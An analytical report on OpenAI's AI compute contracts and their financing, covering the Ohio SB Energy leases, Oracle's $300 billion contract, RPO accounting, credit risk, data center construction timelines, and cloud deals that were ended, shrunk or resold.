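Adding up the gigawatts in such a list overstates what OpenAI will get, because a chip maker and a cloud company can both announce the same capacity. AMD's 6 GW of chips have to go into data centers, and TensorWave's 457 MW may well be part of that 6 GW.

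OpenAI has not disclosed how it could get out of the Oracle, Microsoft or Amazon contracts. Sources disagree about whether its CoreWeave deal has a firm minimum. Tunguz calls the $22.4 billion committed spending, made up of an $11.9 billion contract and two expansions. Moerdler treats it as a ceiling that guarantees CoreWeave no revenue, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* also describes it as "up to" $22.4 billion.

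Moerdler sees little near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He worries more about smaller firms that borrow at high rates and depend on continued demand for leased capacity. His $614 billion figure could also fall or shift to later years if developers finish late, cancel projects or change their hardware orders.

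### The Ohio leases

More is known about the Ohio leases because SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has filed for its own IPO. In August 2026 OpenAI signed 17 leases for about 8 GW at a campus in Pike County, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. That is four times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the lease term as 10 years, but the law firm that negotiated the deal says 20, which is also the maximum length of Nvidia's guarantee.

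Latitude Media found in the prospectus that SB Energy had no data centers in operation when it filed and had not started building this one. On November 18, Pike County (2026) was still asking residents to comment on proposed terms, including a 15-year property tax exemption for each building, before it could reach a definitive agreement with the company. SB Energy reports a backlog of $439 billion but expects to earn only about $1 billion of it within 24 months. In its filing, the company calls the backlog "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions", as quoted in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

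The rent also gives OpenAI only a place to put 8 GW of computing equipment, and most of the cost of filling it is still to come. About $430 billion of the backlog is for data centers, and SB Energy has contracts for nearly 9 GW. Over 20 years that comes to about $2.4 billion per gigawatt per year, a quarter or less of Amodei's price for rented compute. The difference must be mostly the cost of chips, which Nvidia will supply.

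Nvidia has agreed to support OpenAI's credit for the first 4.25 GW. Under the terms in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, if OpenAI failed to pay, Nvidia could take over a lease, make the landlord look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It could also delay the decision for up to a year while covering certain costs. Nvidia's obligations stop if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating or terminates the lease "in accordance with its terms". So OpenAI has some right to leave, but the conditions and price of leaving are not public.

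The guarantee makes it more likely that somebody will use the first half of the campus, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that will be OpenAI. The landlord wanted the guarantee, which suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay rent for 20 years was not enough to borrow against.

### Capacity and spending so far

OpenAI had 0.2 GW of power capacity in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to figures disclosed by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and reported by 3DTested. The figures probably exclude the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI estimates would add around 25%.

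OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to media reports. If its capacity grew evenly over the year, it averaged about 1.25 GW. OpenAI therefore paid about $13 billion per gigawatt, which is in the middle of Amodei's range.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion figure for 2026 under oath at a trial in May, according to Quartz (2026). If capacity grows from 1.9 GW to the 5–6 GW that outside analysts expect, it will average about 3.7 GW, and $50 billion will again come to $13–14 billion per gigawatt. The spending plan and the capacity forecasts are therefore consistent, but both are still forecasts. When Epoch AI published its estimates in September, OpenAI's latest capacity figure was for the end of 2025.

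The plan for 2027 is already less certain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) describes discussions at OpenAI about revising its capacity expectations after several candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won in the November elections. The report comes from a minor outlet and gives no new figure, but local permits could plausibly delay a company that depends on so many new sites.

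### What a forecaster would have got right and wrong

A forecaster who had only Altman's late-2025 statement of $1.4 trillion and 30 GW over eight years would have far overestimated OpenAI's spending in 2026 and far underestimated its capacity. Spreading the money evenly gives $175 billion a year, three and a half times what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. Assuming capacity grows at a steady rate gives about 2.7 GW at the end of 2026, around half of what analysts expected by May.

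Extending the tripling trend would have worked better. It gives 5.7 GW at the end of 2026, which is within the analysts' range, but 17 GW a year later, well above OpenAI's own "low double-digit" forecast. By the end of 2030 it gives more than 460 GW, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. Altman's total would have been useful for these later years, because it showed that even OpenAI's most ambitious public plan assumed much slower growth after the first year or two.

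If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and $856 billion over the five years, its spending must grow about 65% a year. Under February's plan the rate was about 45%. Both rates are far below the threefold growth of the past. Unlike Anthropic's contracts, OpenAI's totals include deals it hopes to sign, so they imply that the company expects its spending growth to slow. But the projection rose by at least a quarter in five months, so the slowdown could easily be milder than the July plan implies.

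It is still unclear whether the 30 GW will arrive at all. The first Amazon contract, worth $38 billion over seven years, will provide an earlier check, since its planned capacity was due to come online by the end of 2026, according to Tunguz. HSBC's forecast was more cautious. In November 2025, the bank counted 36 GW in OpenAI's deals and expected only a third of it, or 12 GW, to be online by the end of the decade, as Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI hopes to have that capacity three years earlier.

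### Why announce such large totals?

Skeptics think OpenAI uses large totals to raise money and bargain with suppliers. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". HSBC projected a funding shortfall of $207 billion by 2030. On OpenAI's own July figures, compute and infrastructure would cost slightly more than the $840 billion of revenue it forecasts for the five years, even before salaries. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, but the Financial Times reported that this would run out by 2028, so the plan depends on continued confidence from investors and suppliers.

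The warrants OpenAI received from SB Energy are the best evidence for the bargaining part. The developer gave OpenAI these rights to buy shares at a set price in exchange for becoming a tenant. They were worth about $3.6 billion in January 2026 and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*. OpenAI earns them in stages after SB Energy's IPO, as the developer's market value passes certain thresholds. Since that value rests largely on OpenAI's leases, OpenAI makes money if investors take its promises seriously. So far they have been wary. Cape Fear Advisors cites a report that SB Energy postponed its share sale because investors' offers fell short of the $50 billion valuation it wanted, and The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* describes a further delay.

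The fundraising part fits the record less well. If OpenAI inflated its totals to attract investors, February 2026 was an odd time to present a smaller one, since the company was about to close a round of more than $100 billion. Investors were probably more worried about overspending than about a lack of ambition. The $856 billion figure, by contrast, appeared in a presentation written for a computing deal, where the other side would want to see a large customer. Two cases are too few to prove that OpenAI adjusts its totals to the audience, but a forecaster should find out who a total was presented to before using it.

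OpenAI says it has to order early because compute is scarce. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar writes that infrastructure "must be planned years before it is needed", while demand changes much faster. Hess's *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026) also links the July increase to intense competition for computing power. Market evidence supports this explanation. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% during the year, and Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter show the risk of reserving too little.

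Friar also argues that more compute would have brought faster growth in customers and sales, and notes that revenue tripled along with capacity, from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion and then more than $20 billion. This is weaker evidence because a company whose sales triple can afford three times as much compute and needs it to serve its users. Sales and compute would therefore rise together even if the extra capacity had attracted no additional customers.

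Scarcity is a good reason to sign contracts early, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would announce a $1.4 trillion target, which reserves no chips. At most, the announcement might persuade suppliers to build more factories, and a contract with a guaranteed minimum would do that better. OpenAI's explanation is therefore convincing for contracts that deliver compute soon, such as the first Amazon deal, but the skeptics explain the headline total better.

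OpenAI's leaders don't seem to agree on the right amount either. OODA Loop reports that cloud spending has caused tension between Altman and Friar. In the same July post, Friar writes that "technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects advance", so OpenAI considers at least some of its plans conditional. If sales disappoint, the first sign may be projects that start later than planned, without an announcement that the total has changed.

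## Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI

OpenAI's largest known cloud contract is with Oracle, a company that first became known for its database software. Cloud services grew from 37% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2024 to 51% in fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31, 2026, according to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026).

On July 22, 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Oracle planned 4.5 GW of new US data centers as part of Stargate, OpenAI's construction program with Oracle and other partners. Together with a campus already under construction in Abilene, Texas, this would bring the total to more than 5 GW and 2 million chips, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The price became public in September 2025. OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Oracle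 насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

If the $300 billion pays for the 4.5 GW, OpenAI will pay an average of $60 billion a year, or $13.3 billion per gigawatt. That is about what it paid for cloud computing in 2025. But the first year's bill will probably be far below the average, because most of the 4.5 GW did not yet exist in late 2026.

### How the contract entered Oracle's RPO

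Oracle (2025) reported remaining performance obligations (RPO) of $455 billion for August 31, 2025, up 359% from a year earlier. The increase of about $356 billion is large enough to include the whole OpenAI contract. Oracle attributed the next quarter's growth to "Meta, NVIDIA, and others", so OpenAI had almost certainly signed by the end of August.

| Date | Oracle's RPO | Main source of the increase |
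|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | $455 billion | Almost certainly OpenAI |
| November 30, 2025 | $523 billion | Meta, Nvidia and others |
| February 28, 2026 | $553 billion | AI contracts, mostly with chips that customers prepaid or supplied |
| May 31, 2026 | $638 billion | More contracts of the same kind |
| August 31, 2026 | $664 billion | More than $30 billion of new AI contracts |

OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion, according to the rating agency S&P, as reported in 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. Dubitsky (2026) estimates in *AI Patient Zero* that OpenAI's share of the $664 billion is about 45%, or $299 billion. Both estimates are consistent with a $300 billion contract from which Oracle has earned little revenue so far.

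### What a contract needs to count as RPO

ASC 606, the American accounting standard for revenue, sets the conditions for counting a contract toward remaining performance obligations (RPO). Both companies must have approved the contract and committed to it. The contract must state what each side will get and on what payment terms, and it must have commercial substance, meaning that it changes the supplier's expected cash flows. The supplier must also consider it probable that it will collect substantially all the money it earns. A customer's options to make further purchases generally don't count until the customer uses them.

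Under these rules, if a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, the supplier may count only the payments for the period before the customer could leave. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX would therefore add only about three months of payments to RPO. Oracle seems to count close to the full $300 billion, so OpenAI probably can't leave without a substantial penalty, though neither company has publicly explained the terms for leaving.

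If a supplier would stop serving a customer who doesn't pay, its test of the customer's ability to pay has to cover only the services it would deliver before stopping. Oracle could therefore report $300 billion of RPO without believing that OpenAI will ever have $300 billion. Oracle also doesn't have to repeat the test unless the facts change significantly.

The standard does not require the supplier to have land, power or chips. A delay barely changes total RPO, so the expected timing of the revenue is more informative. Oracle expected to earn about 13% of its $664 billion RPO, or $86 billion, in the 12 months after August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). If Oracle keeps signing contracts and that percentage stays low, its backlog may be moving further into the future.

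Oracle's unchanged revenue target is a reason not to treat RPO growth as growth in near-term compute. At an investor event in October 2025, the company forecast revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030. A year later it repeated that figure, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), although RPO had grown by $209 billion in the year to August. Perhaps the new contracts run mostly beyond 2030, Oracle had assumed from the start that it would sign them, or delays elsewhere canceled out the gain.

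### Who pays for the construction

Oracle and its partners have to build before OpenAI pays. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 4.5 GW costs about $171 billion up front. Running each gigawatt costs another $0.9 billion a year. OpenAI's payments, at $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year, would take about three years to recover the up-front cost, even without interest. If a building opened in 2027 and OpenAI stopped paying in 2029, the building's backers would lose money unless they found another tenant.

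Oracle cannot cover this from its own cash flow. Its capital expenditures in fiscal 2026 were $55.7 billion, which was $23.7 billion more than the cash its operations generated. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from share sales that year, and planned to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027. It raised half of that $40 billion by selling shares over the summer of 2026. In early November it sold another $9.9 billion of shares and $10.0 billion of notes paying 7% to 8.65% interest.

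Landlords borrow to build most of the data centers, then rent them to Oracle. By August 31, 2026, Oracle had signed $288 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers, which was more than twice its $125 billion of borrowings. Leasing spares Oracle the construction cost, but Oracle will owe the rent even if OpenAI leaves.

Oracle's customers pay for some of the chips. By June 2026, its large AI contracts included $75 billion of hardware that customers had prepaid or supplied themselves. In the quarter to August, prepayments made up $11.4 billion of Oracle's $23.1 billion of operating cash flow. Most of the growth in Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO) between December 2025 and May 2026 came from contracts with prepaid or customer-supplied hardware. OpenAI signed earlier, so Oracle probably has to finance more of that contract itself.

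Equipment suppliers can also let a buyer pay later or lend it money, which is known as vendor financing. Dolphin Research divides Oracle's capital spending for fiscal 2027 into about $70 billion of the company's own cash and $20–25 billion from customer prepayments and the timing of payments to manufacturers. It doesn't count that timing as vendor financing. However, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reports that by October Oracle was listing vendor financing among the ways it would reduce its up-front costs.

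### "Fully funded"

At its investor day on October 28, 2026, Oracle tried to reassure shareholders after its stock had fallen by about a third that year. It promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new capital before June 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. It expected spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had expected it to be negative in fiscal 2029. The shares closed up 10.7%. Oracle raised the entire $20 billion within a week.

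On November 20, Oracle stated that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It added that vendor financing was in place and that any further talks with vendors were "just additional options". It called any future media reports to the contrary "incorrect and wrong". *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) notes that Oracle did not identify the reports it meant and published the post one minute after US markets closed. Oracle's mention of private talks suggests that it expected a story saying it was asking suppliers for more help.

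Oracle's claim is credible for the next year or so. S&P estimated in July that the company's cash deficit could widen to $42 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). If that is the deficit for fiscal 2027, the $40 billion that Oracle raised covers nearly all of it. Funding for the first half of fiscal 2028 is less secure, because spending will still be near its peak and Oracle has promised not to raise more money from investors. It will depend on vendor financing, prepayments and whatever cash it has left. The statement gave no amount for the vendor financing.

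Plans like these can also change quickly. S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's fiscal 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion. "Fully funded" describes only Oracle's side of the deal. The forecast of positive cash flow in fiscal 2029 assumes that customers pay, and OpenAI is by far the largest of them.

### What lenders and rating agencies think

S&P cut Oracle's credit rating on July 9, 2026, to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. 界面新闻's *标普下调甲骨文信用评级至“BBB-”，称AI基础设施投资加大信用风险* (2026) reports that S&P left the outlook at "stable", which means it did not expect to cut the rating again soon. S&P called OpenAI a key credit risk for Oracle. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would have large amounts of idle capacity, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare machines for their own services. Another cut would force some funds that can hold only investment-grade debt to sell Oracle's bonds.

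Some commentators consider even this rating too generous, including Koharki (2026) in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. Dubitsky thinks the rating is six notches too high and describes OpenAI as in effect renting Oracle's investment-grade status. That description is fair, because lenders who would hesitate to finance 4.5 GW for OpenAI will finance it for Oracle.

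The market for credit default swaps puts a price on the risk. A swap is insurance against a borrower's default, and on October 19 a five-year swap on Oracle cost 295 basis points, or $2.95 a year for every $100 of debt. As a rough rule,

annual price = annual probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default

Traders usually assume that lenders would lose 60% in a default. The implied probability of default is then 2.95/60, or 4.9% a year, which compounds to about 22% over five years. A year earlier, the price was under 60 basis points, which implied less than 5% over five years. These figures overstate the actual risk, since sellers of insurance charge extra for bearing it, but the increase is large. The price was still around 300 basis points on November 12, after the investor day and the November fundraising, so Oracle's new plan had impressed lenders much less than shareholders.

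Lenders have doubts about OpenAI too. 董 reports that SoftBank had to cut a loan secured on OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value the shares.

### From signature to working chips

Abilene, the oldest Stargate site, has the longest construction record. Its developer, Crusoe, broke ground in June 2024, and Oracle began delivering chips a year later. In March 2025, Crusoe expected to have power for all eight buildings, 1.2 GW in total, by mid-2026. On November 20, 2026, Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete" and said OpenAI had trained its Astra-6 model there. If "complete" means powered, the last buildings are at least five months late. OpenAI could already train a leading model on the finished part, so the delay set it back less than the completion date alone would suggest.

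| Site | Plan | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW powered by mid-2026 | Nearly complete in November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | First building in the second half of 2026 | Fully permitted; Oracle expected to hand over the first chips within weeks of November 20 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | Late because of problems with the gas supply |
| The Barn, Michigan | About 1 GW | Construction has begun |

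The information on New Mexico and Michigan comes from ServerNews, and the Texas updates come from Oracle, which has an interest in appearing to be on schedule. Project Jupiter matters most for the total because its 2.45 GW is more than half of the contract's 4.5 GW. Lenders are also worried about the project. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for the site traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. Oracle's problems with gas extend beyond this project, and it has resorted to trucking liquefied natural gas to its data centers.

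If Shackelford stays on schedule, the first chips under the new contract will start running about 17 months after the July 2025 announcement. Oracle expects its total capacity to pass 10 GW by the end of fiscal 2028. If that includes all of OpenAI's 4.5 GW, OpenAI will have its full capacity within 34 months of the announcement. A reasonable estimate for a contract that requires new buildings is therefore a year and a half to the first usable capacity, two years to half the total and about three years to all of it. Abilene's record suggests adding around six months for delays. Chips can arrive faster when the buildings already exist. Anthropic's first Google chips under its Broadcom-backed lease were arriving by August 2026, nine months after it announced its $50 billion infrastructure plan.

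Oracle's recent deliveries make the 2028 target look ambitious but possible. Oracle (2026) reported that it delivered 850 MW in the quarter to August, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. To add the 7 GW it has promised by May 2028, it would have to average about 1 GW a quarter for seven quarters, 18% more than in the August quarter, its best so far.

A short delay can greatly change a forecast for a particular date. Suppose Oracle delivers the 4.5 GW at a steady pace from December 2026 to May 2028. OpenAI would have 3.25 GW at the end of 2027 and would pay about $23 billion for 2027. If every site ran six months late, OpenAI would have 1.75 GW and would pay about $7 billion.

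### Will money limit delivery?

Epoch AI's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that money won't be the immediate limit. Besides the $34.5 billion for chips, Epoch found about $15.2 billion of debt for buildings. Five project companies borrowed it to build 1.43 GW of capacity, which they will lease to Fluidstack, a cloud company that serves Anthropic. Google agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The lenders committed the money before construction began, and Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced the plan.

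Oracle plays a similar role in the OpenAI deal to the one Google and Broadcom play in Anthropic's, but Oracle's credit is much weaker. Its November notes pay up to 8.65%, about as much as the part of Anthropic's chip debt that Broadcom doesn't back. The comparison is imperfect because some of Oracle's notes run for 20 years and the chip lease lasts five, but investors clearly don't regard Oracle as a safe guarantor. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore applies less well to OpenAI's contract than to Anthropic's.

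In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on the starting date used for the cash flow trend. Oracle's spending had already exceeded its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not until the third quarter of 2028.

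Once their capital spending exceeds their cash flow, the five companies together will have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding. All five are profitable, so they can do this for a while. But if both trends continued, they would need these sources for 28% of their capital spending one year after the crossing and 48% after two years. Epoch AI presents the trends as simple extrapolations, and neither is likely to last that long. Either AI revenue will make cash flow grow faster, or spending will slow down.

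Investors had not objected much to AI capital spending by mid-2026. Wall Street's forecast of that spending for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026), even as Amazon's 12-month free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

Smaller cloud companies already find it harder to raise money. An article in The Information about a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda argues that capital has become the main bottleneck in AI construction. All three companies specialize in renting out AI computing and have no other large business to fund their expansion, so their experience is weak evidence about Google's. Scarcity protects these specialists for now, but Bernstein's Moerdler expects them to come under more pressure if supply bottlenecks ease, according to EconoTimes. Compute would then be easier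 to find elsewhere, and the specialists would still have their expensive debt.

Oracle falls between the two groups. Its software business brings in steady cash, but it borrows at high rates and has little use of its own for 4.5 GW of AI chips. For 2027, construction delays and insufficient gas supply look like bigger threats to the OpenAI contract than a lack of money. Money would become the bigger threat if OpenAI's sales disappointed, because OpenAI would struggle to pay just as Oracle's lenders lost confidence.

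Money already limits which new contracts Oracle can sign. Oracle booked more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the summer of 2026 and assured investors that they would not increase the amount it needed to raise. ServerNews reports that in the great majority of these contracts, customers prepay, bring their own hardware or make similar arrangements. Until its cash flow improves, Oracle would have to break its promise to investors to take on another contract like OpenAI's, unless the customer or a supplier paid for most of the equipment.

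## Contracts that were ended, resold or never signed

Most of the capacity in Oracle's contract with OpenAI doesn't exist yet, so neither company has had much chance to back out. Four other deals have a longer record. In three of them, a company shrank its plan, let a contract run out or withdrew before signing. In the fourth, between SpaceX and Anthropic, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, but the deal has grown.

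### Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia (2025) and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt went into service. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026 and would use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the full $100 billion would have covered about a quarter of the up-front cost of 10 GW.

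The companies expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks". Ten weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, had said they were still working on a definitive agreement. Kress added that Nvidia's forecast of roughly $500 billion in demand for its newest systems did not include the deal. Nvidia had already warned investors in a November filing, quoted by Wccftech, that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements".

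At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled because some people inside Nvidia doubted it. Its sources said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had privately criticized a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business. Huang called the idea that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense", but a day later he told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). When asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he said that was "up to OpenAI".

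The companies eventually agreed on a much smaller investment. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on February 27, announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion as part of a $110 billion funding round. It also said OpenAI would use 5 GW of Vera Rubin systems, 3 GW for inference and 2 GW for training, but gave no dates or prices. CTV News describes the $30 billion as a replacement for the $100 billion deal. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026), Huang says OpenAI's plan to go public left little opportunity to invest more. That doesn't explain why the companies failed to sign in autumn 2025, so the reported doubts probably mattered too.

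In August, Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio. The guarantee shrank from a proposed $250 billion to under $120 billion before anyone signed it, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia (2026) disclosed a final cap of $105 billion on leases for 4.25 GW, which is roughly half the rent if SB Energy's backlog is a good guide. In return, the site will use Nvidia's hardware almost exclusively. Nvidia may also choose to back another 3.8 GW.

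The planned capacity shrank less than the planned funding. If the 5 GW and the 4.25 GW don't overlap, they add up to nearly the original 10 GW, but much of that capacity will come late. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that the first 800 MW in Ohio should come online by 2028. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin only in its quarter from August to October 2026, and supplies were tight. To get a full gigawatt by December, OpenAI would have needed a large share of the early output.

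Meanwhile, Nvidia's data center revenue rose to $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 117% from a year earlier. Some of the chips Nvidia sold still reached OpenAI through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, as they had before the letter of intent.

### Microsoft's 2023 contract with Oracle

In November 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reported that Microsoft had been turning off machines it rented from Oracle. The machines had older Nvidia chips that no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Microsoft had used them to run AI models for conversational searches on Bing, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Winds Down Oracle AI Capacity Used for Bing, Bloomberg Reports* (2026). The companies never disclosed the price.

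Some coverage, including ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026), described this as an exit from the 2023 agreement, but Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had declined to renew it. A forecaster who relied on the contract in 2023 would have been right for its whole term, and wrong only in assuming that Microsoft would keep the machines afterward.

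It isn't public who uses them now. Oracle says demand for older chips remains strong and that customers have renewed contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. That suggests Oracle can find another tenant, but the premium comes only from customers who chose to renew, so chips that their first tenant rejected may rent for less.

Microsoft's commitments to neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, rose from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year, according to ServerNews, so it was not cutting back on rented compute in general. It was also reviewing those contracts, taking more control of some partners' construction projects and dropping others it considered risky. Microsoft calls such changes a normal and responsible way to manage large projects.

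In June 2026, reporters described another failed deal between Microsoft and Oracle, saying Microsoft had abandoned a planned $3 billion cloud purchase because Oracle's service lacked a security certification that the US government requires. *Microsoft didn't walk away from a $3 billion cloud deal* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Oracle called the details inaccurate. Even if the original story was right, the purchase was only planned, so Microsoft did not break a contract.

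### Microsoft's data center leases in 2025

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft was scaling back some of its data center plans. They said it had let more than 1 GW of agreements on large sites expire and had withdrawn from several deals of about 100 MW each. According to Fortune (2025), the analysts drew on information from industry contacts and stressed that this was only their interpretation. Some observers took the news as a sign that demand for AI was weaker than the industry had expected.

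Microsoft's spending kept rising. When the cancellations were reported, the company repeated its plan to spend over $80 billion on AI infrastructure in the fiscal year ending June 2025, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Reportedly Canceled Some Planned Datacenter Capacity*. By mid-2026 it planned to spend about $190 billion a year, according to Simply Wall St's *Microsoft (MSFT) Scraps $3 Billion Oracle Deal After FedRAMP Roadblock*. The article assigns that figure to fiscal 2026, which was nearly over by then, so it may be the plan for the following year. The two figures may also cover slightly different things, but that would not explain all of such a large increase.

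SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, thinks Microsoft made a mistake and then changed course. Microsoft began looking for any capacity it could get soon, by building, leasing or renting from neoclouds, even in remote places.

Thurrott suggests a different reason for the dropped leases. Microsoft had recently changed its agreement with OpenAI to let the lab use other suppliers when Microsoft passed on a project. Microsoft may therefore have reserved more capacity than it now needed and left some of OpenAI's demand to companies such as Oracle. This explanation fits well with what happened five months after the TD Cowen report, when OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 GW of new data centers, several times the capacity that Microsoft had reportedly given up. Oracle may not have taken over the same sites, but OpenAI's demand had clearly not disappeared.

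Both explanations could be true. Either way, a forecaster who treated Microsoft's leases as a measure of industry demand would have predicted a slowdown just before a boom. On an August 2026 investor call, Nvidia (2026) put capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers at nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2027. Nvidia benefits from optimism about such spending, but its 2026 figure is not far above the $730 billion that Wall Street expected in July.

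### Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's Colossus

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, agreed in May 2026 to rent computing capacity to Anthropic. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a 90-day notice period, according to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison quotes. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX made the machines available. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson also confirmed the monthly price.

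Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of the newer Colossus 2. It planned to use them mainly to serve Claude subscribers. SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2 and described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". The lease therefore did not add to the world's supply of chips, though it probably brought some idle ones into use.

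The $15 billion a year that Anthropic pays looks high for the chips in Colossus 1 alone. If they need about as much power per chip as OpenAI's did at the end of 2024, the site uses roughly a third of a gigawatt. At Amodei's rough price, that much capacity would cost $3–5 billion a year. Either Colossus 2 supplies a large part of the compute or Anthropic is paying a lot extra for machines that already work. The second explanation would fit its expensive third quarter. The SpaceX fee comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, so it may account for most of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term commitments.

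Under the exit right, SpaceX could give notice if rental prices rose, then look for a tenant who would pay more or take the chips back to train Grok. Anthropic could give notice if prices fell or if its cheaper long-term capacity arrived.

Anthropic's relationship with SpaceX has lasted so far, and by October 2026 the maximum value of their deals had risen to $120.5 billion. We can't tell from the May prospectus whether the later agreements have the same notice period.

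### A lab's commitment and the industry's capacity

When a lab loses compute, the effect on the total depends on who gets the chips. Suppose Anthropic uses 5 GW, including 1 GW rented from SpaceX, and SpaceX uses another 2 GW itself, for a total of 7 GW.

| What happens to the 1 GW | Anthropic uses | SpaceX uses | Total in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps renting it | 5 GW | 2 GW | 7 GW |
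| SpaceX takes it back for Grok | 4 GW | 3 GW | 7 GW |
| Anthropic leaves and nobody replaces it | 4 GW | 2 GW | 6 GW |

In the second case, a forecast that Anthropic would use 5 GW would be 25% too high, but a forecast of 7 GW in total would be exactly right. Even in the third case, the chips exist, and SpaceX could cut the price until somebody wanted them.

A canceled plan for a new building is different because the developer may fail to find another tenant and never build it. But if chips are scarcer than buildings, the chips meant for that site will go elsewhere.

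Nvidia has promised to rent capacity from some AI cloud companies, typically for six years, if they buy its hardware. The cloud companies can stop serving Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to customers who pay more. These commitments totaled $36 billion in July 2026. They shrink as other customers use the machines, so a fall in the total could be a sign of strong demand. Nvidia also had $20 billion of data center leases that had not started and that it expected to hand over to other companies.

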